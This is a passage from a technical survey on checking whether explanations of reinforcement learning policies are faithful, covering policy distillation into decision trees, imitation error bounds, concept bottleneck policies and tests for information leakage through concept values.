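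Memory could have weakened this test, because an agent can infer joint velocities from past joint positions. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues also gave a balance-recovery policy the readings from two earlier steps, and found that the current readings mattered much more. Another agent could still learn to rely on past readings when it has fewer current ones.

Yu and colleagues wanted to know which sensors a robot needs. Their results are good evidence on that question, but weaker evidence on whether the original policies ignored the other five types of reading, which still accounted for about 20% of the importance. Some of those readings are also redundant. For example, the position of a foot relative to the body can be calculated from the joint angles and the lengths of the leg segments. A policy that used foot positions directly could therefore lose that input and, after retraining,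 walk just as well by using the joint angles instead.

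## Distilling a policy into a readable one

Distillation trains a student to imitate the original policy, its teacher, which constrains the student more closely to that policy than retraining from reward does. If the student is simple enough to read, it is both the rebuilt policy and the explanation. As an explanation, it is a stronger claim than a list of features because it also specifies the rule that turns those features into actions.

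The most common readable student is a decision tree. At each branching point, or node, it compares one feature with a threshold, and each path ends in a leaf that gives an action. Other students are short programs or linear rules, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distilled a network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a tree with one test and two leaves. The tree earned the full 200 points, as the network did. The agent observes four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole), so one of them is enough to earn full reward, though the network may still have used the other three.

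### Whose states and whose actions

The main imitation methods all take their actions from the teacher. They differ in which states the student trains on and how much each state counts. Behaviour cloning is the simplest:

1. Run the teacher and record every state it visits and the action it takes there.
2. Fit a student that predicts the action from the state.

A cloned student never trains on states that the teacher avoids. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to solve this problem:

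1. Train a first student by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the action the teacher would take in each of those states, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Fit a new student to all the data collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that does best in validation.

VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues propose for trees, uses the same loop but resamples the data before fitting each tree. It draws each state with a probability proportional to

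$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a).$$

$V(s)$ is the return the teacher gets from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ first and then following the teacher. The weight is therefore the return lost by taking the worst possible action. If the worst action loses a delivery robot 1 point on a wide pavement and 50 points at a kerb, VIPER is 50 times as likely to draw the kerb state. Q-DAgger, the general version of the method, applies the same weight to any kind of student.

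The weights make the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

Bastani and colleagues also describe a task in which the student that agrees most with the teacher earns nothing. The teacher walks left along a corridor, turns down just before the end and collects $T$ points. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that turn, but earns 0. A student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but finds a different reward that is less than 1 point smaller than the teacher's. The first student therefore ranks higher if mistakes are simply counted, but lower if they are weighted by the return they lose.

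The second student is the better controller, but it would be a bad explanation because it walks the opposite way from the teacher. VIPER's weights can cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a robot can pass a chair equally well on the left or the right, and it chooses by the brightness of the room. If those are its only two actions, VIPER gives this state a weight of 0 and never samples it, so the tree leaves out brightness even though the teacher uses it. To find out what the teacher uses, a tester should also measure action agreement without the weights.

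### How small errors add up

Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the student $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the teacher $\pi$ in a share $\epsilon$ of the states that the *teacher* visits. Ross and colleagues quote an earlier bound on how much return the student can lose:

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \leq T^2 \epsilon.$$

The student makes up to $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average along the teacher's path. A single mistake can take it into states it was never trained on, where it may lose all the remaining points, up to $T$.

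If $\epsilon$ is instead the share of disagreement in the states that the *student* visits, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \leq u T \epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, DAgger finds a student that satisfies this kind of bound up to an added constant. Their proof doesn't cover decision trees, because it needs a convex loss, so VIPER uses the loop without that guarantee.

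For example, suppose a car earns 1 point for every step it spends on the road, and a student steers off the road in one in every 1,000 road states. A cloned student has no examples of how to return, so assume it never does. A DAgger student has trained on off-road states and returns after losing one point, which makes $u$ equal to 1.

| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, cloned student | 4.9 | 18.8 |
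| Bound for cloning, $T^2\epsilon$ | 10 | 40 |
| Expected loss, DAgger student | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Doubling the length of the episode nearly quadruples the cloned student's loss but only doubles the DAgger student's, although both agree with the teacher in 99.9% of road states. If the road runs along a cliff, DAgger can't help, because even the teacher couldn't recover from a mistake, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the two bounds are the same.

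*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the number of demonstrations cloning needs can grow only in proportion to the length of the episode, if the teacher is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step, and the student learns by maximising the probability of the teacher's actions. But the main results also assume that some policy of the student's type can reproduce the teacher exactly, which a small tree usually can't. For continuous actions, such as motor forces, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of simple imitation methods can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

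High agreement between a student policy and its teacher guarantees little about the student's return. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) distils policies into decision lists, which are ordered rules where the first match applies. It bounds the loss of discounted return by $2R_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\epsilon$ is the fraction of states in which the student and teacher disagree. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 200 for a student that agrees with its teacher in 99% of states. No policy can earn a return above 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

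So when a student does badly, the fault may lie in the imitation method rather than the features. DAgger reduces this risk, but it also makes the student copy the teacher in states unfamiliar to the teacher. In a simple navigation task, *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that the teacher's guidance became less reliable further from its usual path. Copying the teacher's actions there is still faithful to the teacher, but the tree may use many of its branches for states that the teacher never reaches by itself.

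### Which students match their teachers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used these methods in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* to distil existing networks into about 40,000 students. The students were linear rules, ordinary trees, oblique trees (which test weighted sums of features) and small neural networks. About 35,000 of them learned classic control tasks such as balancing a pole, 5,000 learned to move robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 learned Atari games from a list of objects instead of pixels.

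On classic control, the students almost always matched their teachers. On MuJoCo and Atari, they scored lower on average, even with the best imitation method. DAgger clearly beat cloning wherever Kohler and colleagues compared them. Small networks tended to score highest on classic control, and trees did best on Atari. No student solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose object list contains 180 numbers.

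Kohler and colleagues estimated readability without human readers. They rewrote each student as plain Python code, then measured the code's size and how long it took to choose an action. Trees choose quickly because each decision follows a single path, but the code for a whole tree can be longer than the code for a network with a similar number of parameters.

In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, students could become more readable, up to a point, without losing reward. In Pong, only students above a certain level of readability solved the game. A small network gave the best trade-off between readability and reward in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong, so Kohler and colleagues conclude that no kind of student offers the best one on every task.

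A student and its teacher can score equally and still behave differently. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that plays a simplified Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, and both played perfectly in 50 test games. When they checked the tree with a theorem prover, they found that it could miss a ball that starts near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case. They repaired the tree by adding a node, which improved its play but did not make it a closer copy of the network.

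In Atari Pong, the teacher network receives the screen as input, while their tree receives a few numbers describing the ball and the player's own paddle. The tree's perfect score shows that an agent can win without information about the opponent's paddle, but the teacher may still use that information.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves to copy existing networks. The table shows average rewards before pruning.

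| Task | Original network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated runner) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |

The trees had access to every feature, so missing features can't explain the losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the trees had too few leaves. Bastani and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their HalfCheetah tree had 9,757 nodes, or nearly 4,900 leaves, and earned 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for its teacher. However, that teacher was much weaker than Ringer and Tokic's. Compounding errors may also have contributed, because Ringer and Tokic describe training their trees on data that the teacher generated.

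Large trees are hard to use as explanations. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person can follow one decision through 15 tests, but few people could understand the whole policy by reading all 1,800. The features need to be readable too. Qian and colleagues built trees for Ms. Pac-Man that test numbers a neural network extracted from the screen. One test checks whether "feature 13" is at most 0.81, but nobody has said what feature 13 means.

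Ringer and Tokic shrink their trees by pruning. Their best method removes the least-visited nodes in batches, reruns the tree, and accepts the cut if the reward stays above a set limit. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the tree kept 89.8% of its teacher's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52.4% with 116 and 78.4% with 32. Rewards varied so much between episodes that some of the rise between 116 and 32 leaves may be chance. The method doesn't check whether the pruned tree still chooses the teacher's actions, so pruning can produce a readable policy that performs well but describes the teacher less and less accurately.

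### When the student outscores its teacher

In the table, the LunarLander tree scored 233 points to its teacher's 149. An improvement this clear means that the two policies act differently somewhere, as with the Duckietown agent that earned more reward from masked images. A higher score is therefore evidence against a faithful copy, just as a lower one is.

Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. If so, the tree's rules wouldn't explain why the teacher landed badly, because the tree itself lands well.

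Qian and colleagues found an even larger difference with another LunarLander agent. Their tree agreed with the teacher in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the teacher's return. Logistic regression, a linear rule that gives each action a probability, agreed in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the teacher's return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly evaluates its tree mainly by whether it stays balanced for 1,000 steps. These priorities suit someone who wants to replace the network rather than explain it.

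Randomness can also produce a difference in score. Many teachers sample their actions from a probability distribution, while a tree always gives the same action in the same state. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* points out that a teacher can get better or worse if it always takes its most probable action. A tester should therefore also run that version of the teacher. If it scores as high as the student, the student's lead over the original teacher is no longer a sign of poor copying.

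In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a teacher network into a decision tree. The teacher prevents overloads in a simulated power grid by changing how the grid's parts are connected. The tree earned an average reward of 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the teacher. They think the teacher's random choices explain part of the difference, but the tree's action also differed from the teacher's most probable action in 21.7% of the test states.

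They then shuffled the values of each feature to see how much each policy relied on it. The teacher relied mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which parts of the grid were connected to each other. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that shuffling can mislead when features are correlated. Still, someone who read the tree to learn which features the teacher uses would probably identify the wrong ones.

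The 78.3% agreement is also hard to judge without a baseline. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action, so a student that ignored every feature might also agree with the teacher often. A tester can check this by measuring the agreement of a student that always takes the teacher's most common action.

### Rules learned from an agent's behaviour

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) write their explanations as logic programs. They first define statements about a state, such as "a shelf ready for delivery is one cell to the north", and record which are true each time the agent acts. A search program then looks for a short set of if-then rules that accounts for the recorded actions. In a simulated warehouse, one rule it found was that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and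 a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

Their main measure is the activation rate, the share of the agent's actions that the rules also gave. In the warehouse, the rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The final rules look sensible, but they missed about 70% of what the agents did. The rules for loading a shelf did better than those for moving. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to capture because they can replace each other (three left turns make a right turn).

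The activation rate is more lenient than action agreement because it doesn't penalize rules for also giving actions that the agent didn't take. A program that gave every action in every state would score 100%.

Veronese and colleagues also altered the features in the rules, for example by replacing "carrying a good shelf" with "carrying a bad shelf", and measured how far the activation rate fell. What the robot was carrying and where the good shelves were mattered most, and the positions of other robots mattered least. This identifies the features that the rules depend on, but it is weaker evidence about the network, since the rules account for less than a third of its actions and an even smaller share in larger warehouses. All these figures come from recorded behaviour, so they don't show how well the rules would control a robot.

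A low activation rate can mean either that the statements leave out something the agents use, or that they cover everything relevant but the short rules can't express how the agents use it.

### Missing features or a weak student

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) distinguishes several sources of error in imitation. More data or better training can reduce some of the error, but misspecification error remains because no student of the chosen kind can reproduce the teacher.

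For example, suppose a car brakes whenever its speed is greater than its distance from the car ahead, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and all combinations equally common. Speed and distance determine the action completely. But an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. A tree with 25 equal steps has 50 leaves and is still wrong in 1% of states. A linear rule would be right every time, and so would a tree with a single test if given the difference between speed and distance as a feature.

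A tester can find out whether a low score comes from missing features or a weak student by training four students instead of one. Two are readable, such as small trees, and two are large networks. One of each kind receives only the explained features, and the other receives all the features. All four should learn by the same imitation method from the same amount of data. This table uses invented returns, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the original policy scores 100. Each column shows a different reason why the readable student with only the explained features might score 60.

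| Student | Features are missing | Tree is too weak | Imitation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree, explained features | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Small tree, all features | 92 | 61 | 62 |
| Large network, explained features | 62 | 96 | 61 |
| Large network, all features | 98 | 98 | 63 |

If features are missing, a larger student performs barely any better, but restoring the features improves performance. If the tree is too weak, it performs badly even with every feature, while the large network performs well with only the explained features. If even the large network performs badly with every feature, something is wrong with the imitation, and the test provides no evidence about the explanation.

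The tester can use the same numbers to divide up the gap. In the first column, the small tree falls 40 points short of the original. Replacing the original with the large network with all features loses 2 of those points, withholding features from the network loses another 36, and replacing the network with a tree loses the last 2. If the tester switches to the tree first and then withholds the features, the last two steps lose 6 and 32 points instead. The split depends on the order, so it is best to report both versions.

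The large network with all features is also a better benchmark than a perfect score. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained students of the same design as their teachers, and even those students never fully agreed with them. Testers should apply the four-way comparison to agreement as well as return.

A larger student doesn't always copy better. In the power-grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees and had 190,628 nodes in total. It earned almost the same reward as the single tree but matched the teacher's action in only 63.3% of states. They suspect the training data caused this, because they sampled the teacher's action three times for each state, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels.

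A small tree can also do badly because of the way it was fitted. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible performance for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a distilled tree performs poorly if it can't approximate the teacher well. Another tree of the same size might still do the task well with a different strategy, but it would not explain the teacher.

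Ringer and Tokic's HalfCheetah result provides the score for one of the four cells, the readable student with all features. Suppose someone claims that a few of the runner's sensors determine its actions, and tests this by training a tree of the same size in the same way on those sensors alone. They should first compare its score with 5,023, the score of the tree with every sensor, rather than with the network's 8,898. If the new tree earned 4,900, withholding the other sensors would have lowered its score by only 123 points.

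## Policies that must act through named concepts

A decision tree is only as readable as the features it tests, and people learn little from a test on "feature 13". A concept bottleneck is a layer in the policy made up of quantities that people have names for, such as "the door is open" or "distance to the ball". All information has to pass through this layer before the policy chooses an action. The concepts are the explained features, and the policy is supposed to have access to nothing else.

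### From observation to concepts to action

The policy has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the observation into concept values, and a second network $f$ turns those values into an action:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

Suppose a robot's camera shows a corridor. The predictor $g$ might output 0.9 for "door open" and 0.1 for "person ahead", and $f$ then selects "go forward". If the robot stops at an open door instead, an engineer can look at the concept values to see whether $g$ misclassified the door or $f$ selected the wrong action.

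The standard way to train such a policy, as Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, describe it, adds two losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C.$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which pushes the policy towards higher reward. The second penalises concept values that differ from their labels. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much those errors count. If $\lambda$ is 0, nothing trains the layer's values to match the named concepts, and the policy is an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle.

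*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this joint training from two alternatives. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its outputs. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept values rather than the predicted ones.

### What the gap measures

The gap between a bottleneck policy and an unrestricted one measures how much performance is lost by acting through these concepts. If the gap is close to zero, *some* policy can do the task that way. As with retraining on selected inputs, this is little evidence about any existing network, because the bottleneck policy is new and may use a different strategy. The result is evidence about an existing policy only if the concept values come from that policy's own internal features, or if $f$ learns to copy its actions.

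A bottleneck policy's relative score also depends on the baseline. Ye and colleagues report almost 100% of the maximum reward on five tasks with image input, but their maximum is the score of a policy trained directly on the true concept values. Their figure therefore measures the reward lost by having to predict the concepts from images, not the reward lost by being limited to those concepts. In Pong, the policy trained on the true concepts scored 21 points, the highest possible, so those concepts are enough. In Boxing, it scored 86.05, and an unrestricted agent might have done better.

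Poor labels can also produce a gap. When Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, label the concepts, their policies earned 83% and 88% of the maximum in two grid worlds and less than 25% in the other three tasks. The lists of concepts had not changed, so a missing concept can't explain the drop.

In the version of CartPole with images, even a pass means little, because the four concepts together describe the full state.

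### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, designed a score for concepts found inside a classifier that already exists. Each concept is a direction in the space of the network's internal features, and an input's concept score measures how far its features point that way. The test has three steps:

1. Compute the concept scores of each input and discard the internal features.
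2. Learn a function that turns the concept scores back into internal features.
3. Pass these rebuilt features through the remaining layers of the original network, which stay frozen, and measure accuracy.

The completeness score places the best accuracy obtained this way on a scale from chance to the full network:

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

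Suppose a network recognises ten kinds of animal with 90% accuracy, guessing gives 10%, and the rebuilt features give 74%. The score is then (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.8. This is 1 minus the scaled performance gap, with accuracy in place of return.

Because the later layers stay frozen, the score is more informative about the original network than retraining from scratch would be. But the function in the second step can use any pattern in the concept scores, including ones the original network did not use. The score also counts correct labels, whereas a test of a policy explanation should count matches with the original policy's actions. If guessing matches 25% of the actions and the rebuilt policy matches 85%, the score is (85 − 25)/(100 − 25), which is again 0.8.

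### An early case with Atari games

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) with two layers of concepts. The first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, position, previous position, size and colour. The second applies fixed formulas to those objects to obtain relations, such as the horizontal distance between the player and a flag. A small neural network learns from reward how to act on these relations, and VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree. In one skiing scene, the tree steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away.

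Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with agents that learn from pixels on nine games, with three training runs for each agent. They also trained "guided" SCoBots, removing concepts they considered unimportant and, in Kangaroo and Skiing, adding rewards. The table gives average scores and the scaled gap between the pixel agent and the unguided SCoBot.

| Game | Random | Pixels | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Gap, unguided |
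|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | −1.54 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | −0.06 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | −0.08 |
| Freeway | 0 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 0.02 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | −2.69 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −0.02 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | −0.28 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | undefined |
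| Tennis | −23.8 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.14 |

The paper concludes that SCoBots at least match the pixel agents on every game. The unguided agents' results fit that conclusion, apart from a tiny loss in Freeway, but the guided agent did clearly worse in Boxing. The gap is undefined in Skiing because the pixel agent scored below random play.

The large negative gaps in Asterix and Kangaroo probably come largely from weak pixel agents. On an older version of the games, pixel agents of the same design scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. The two versions aren't directly comparable, since the newer one repeats the previous action at random a quarter of the time and the agents trained on differently scaled rewards. Still, measuring the gap against a poorly trained agent can make it seem that any bottleneck leaves performance intact.

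SCoBots also didn't have to learn their concepts. A program called OCAtari read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory, so the scores don't show how much worse the agents would play if they had to recognise objects in images. To estimate this, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and randomly shifted the rest by a few pixels. Only the Kangaroo agents got noticeably worse.

Removing the relations hurt the trees in six games but the neural networks only in Seaquest. A network can compute a distance that a simple tree can't, as in the braking example, so a concept can look necessary only because the student is too weak to compute it.

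The scores alone don't show how the agents play. The Pong agent followed its opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which became clear only from inspecting the tree.

### Newer policies and their gaps

Someone has to choose the concepts, and the choice affects the gap. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate it. From a large bank of yes-or-no concepts, their method selects a small set that avoids merging states in which the same action leads to very different returns. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such difference between two states that share all their selected concepts. Then the loss of return from any state is at most

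$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Like the bound for decision lists, this one can be too loose to rule anything out, so finding the size of the loss requires an experiment.

Their experiments scaled the rewards in each task from 0 (lowest) to 100 (highest). In CartPole, policies with two concepts never scored above 38. With three concepts, the reward was 77 when the concept predictors were 95% accurate, but at most 43 when they were 85% accurate. A score of about 40 could therefore mean that there are too few concepts or that the network often predicts them incorrectly. Longer training may help distinguish these causes. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, more accurate predictors mainly made learning faster, while more concepts raised the final reward.

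In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) starts from an existing agent. He records its internal features during play, groups them into 64 clusters, and trains a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. The clusters have no names, although people can look at the positions in each one. On a small Go board, one agent's win rate against a standard Go program was 98.5% without this bottleneck and 99.1% with it.

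The results for another agent in the same paper weaken this evidence that the 64 clusters are sufficient. Its network put every position it met during play into a single cluster, so the bottleneck policy gave the same output whatever was on the board. It still won 98% of its games, while a random player won 3.5%. A policy can therefore win almost every game against this opponent without using any information about the board, so we can't infer from a gap of zero which features the original agent used.

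Pravetz also replaced the current cluster with a different one, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. This is good evidence that the clusters cause the bottleneck policy's moves, but they are that policy's only input, so its moves could hardly depend on anything else. Pravetz takes the result as proof that the clusters cause the agent's behaviour. Testing that would require changing the original agent's internal features and seeing whether its moves changed, or at least comparing the two policies' moves. In the Atari game Breakout, the same procedure gave a policy no better than random, so the clusters there had lost something needed for the task.

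*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that combines named concepts with a decision tree. A vision-language model labels training images with yes-or-no statements about the scene, a small network learns to predict these labels, and the tree uses the predictions to choose the robot's next skill, such as opening a door. Wen and colleagues report higher completion rates than other concept-based methods on four long manipulation tasks. But the tree receives the predictions as values between 0 and 1, not as yes or no, and can split them at any threshold. Training also explicitly rewards the concept layer for keeping information that helps to predict the right skill.

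### How a concept value can carry more than its name

Suppose a delivery robot has a single concept, "door open". Behind the door, the customer is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The camera shows which side, but the concept doesn't include it. If the concept predictor and the action network are trained together, the predictor can learn to output 0.83 when the door is open and the customer is on the left, and 0.97 when the customer is on the right. Both values round to "open", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But the action network turns left below 0.9 and right above it, so the robot always turns toward the customer.

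This is leakage through concept values. The information leaks through the exact value of a feature that is always present, whereas in the earlier case it leaked through the choice of features. The usual concept loss for an open door is minus the logarithm of the predicted value, which is 0.19 for a prediction of 0.83 and 0.03 for 0.97. Compared with always answering 0.97, the code adds only about 0.08 to the average concept loss and doubles the number of correct turns. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes the code more heavily, but the predictor could then reduce the penalty by switching to 0.98 and 0.99.

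Parisini and colleagues list a missing concept among the main causes of leakage. This is a problem for a sufficiency test because the gap is meant to reveal missing concepts. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade would also change the encoded information about spread.

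Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a value can predict its concept well and still encode information unrelated to it. They add a training penalty for that unrelated information.

Unlabelled side channels can carry far more information. Some concept policies have an extra layer that passes unnamed information straight to the action network. Delfosse and colleagues left this layer out of SCoBots for that reason. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a direct route for information about the task. Concept embedding models represent each concept as a vector of numbers. Parisini and colleagues found that the additional information in these vectors is the main reason the models perform so well.

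### Testing for leakage

The simplest test is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the action network. In the delivery example, both open-door values become 1, the robot has to guess, and the gap appears. Parisini and colleagues regard models with binary concepts and independent training as free of leakage by construction. Rounding is less reliable if reward still trains the predictor, because the predictor can learn to output a false value for an unimportant concept, such as "lamp on" whenever the customer is on the left. A tester should therefore check each concept's accuracy separately. Positions and speeds can't sensibly be reduced to a single yes or no, but they can be divided into a few coarse ranges, as in Raman and colleagues' experiments.

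Another test is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the action network relies on hidden information, it should do worse, even though its inputs are more accurate. Parisini and colleagues measured this drop in performance by comparing the model's own final layer with one trained on the true concepts from the start. They chose pairs of classifiers that look nearly identical by the usual measures. They used three datasets, of which TabularToy contains rows of numbers and the other two contain images of simple shapes.

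| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Loss with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | A | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| TabularToy | B | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | A | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| dSprites | B | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | A | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points |
| 3dshapes | B | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The two 3dshapes models differ only in the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 for model A and 0.01 for model B. Both predict every concept and label correctly, so an ordinary performance gap would be zero for each, but model B can hardly use the concepts in their plain meaning.

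Parisini and colleagues consider a large loss a sure sign of leakage, but they don't take a small loss as evidence that there is none. Concept embedding models, for example, are given true concepts during training and can do well on this test while leaking more. In some models, a large loss might also have a cause other than leakage, since a final layer that has only received values between zero and one may handle exact zeros and ones poorly.

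For policies, the replacement has to last for whole episodes. When Ye and colleagues corrupted the concept values of their trained policies, the reward fell, and it rose again as they restored the true values one concept at a time. The policies evidently respond to what the concepts mean. To test for leakage, one would compare the reward when every concept has its true value to the reward when the policy uses its own uncorrupted predictions. Interventions can also show what a policy depends on. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) overrode agents' concepts about their teammates in cooperative games, which hurt the performance of the agents that had learned to coordinate.

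A tester can also measure the hidden information directly. Let $c_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{c}_i$ its predicted value, and $y$ the label, which for a policy would be the action. Parisini and colleagues define concepts-task leakage as

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. Take only the moments when the delivery robot's door is open. The true concept is then always 1 and gives 0 bits about the turn, while the predicted value gives the full 1 bit, so the leakage is 1. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the loss with true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

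*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both scores to four kinds of concept classifier, using one training run of each.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (probabilistic concepts) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM (energy-based) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The last model seems almost free of leakage only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. The scores are computed from the concept values, so they can't detect information that bypasses the concepts.

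These scores can also miss a code spread over two concepts. Suppose the last digits of two concept values are both even or both odd when the robot should turn left, and one of each when it should turn right. Neither digit alone predicts the turn or the other digit, so both scores are zero, although the two digits together determine the action. The estimates can be unstable too. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a similar measure on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

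### Comparing with a bottleneck that means nothing

Even without leakage, a small gap may only show that the task doesn't need many numbers. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, trained agents whose narrow layers have no human meaning at all. An encoder turns the observation into a long vector $z$, typically of 256 or 512 numbers, and a fixed matrix $B$ reduces it to $k$ numbers:

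$$h = B^\top z, \qquad B^\top B = I.$$

The matrix $B$ is drawn at random before training, stays fixed, and has $k$ mutually orthogonal columns. The rest of the agent learns as usual and has to act on $h$ alone.

On simple control tasks such as CartPole, the agent needed two numbers to match an agent without the bottleneck. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, it needed one to three. It needed more for full Atari games and simulated robots, but still few compared with the width of the encoder. Todorov and Sabatelli found smooth patterns in the numbers that related to expected return, but no axes that matched meaningful properties of the game.

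This is partly because the narrow layer comes after a trained encoder, which can do most of the computation needed to choose an action and pass on only the result. Their theorem describes a related case. If the best possible value function is a linear function of the encoder's features, and that function has rank $r$, then a layer with $k \geq r$ numbers loses nothing. In a task with two actions, a single number could in principle carry the decision, positive for one action and negative for the other, though training may not find this solution.

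If a policy with eight named concepts matches an unrestricted one, the tester should also train a policy with eight arbitrary numbers. Suppose the unrestricted policy scores 100, the one with named concepts 96 and the one with arbitrary numbers 97. Eight numbers are then enough for the task, but the scores are no evidence that these eight concepts are special. The arbitrary layer needs careful design, because it can fail for reasons unrelated to its width. On a simulated humanoid, a non-orthogonal random matrix did worse than $B$ at the same width, and on the Atari game Phoenix a trainable matrix sometimes collapsed.

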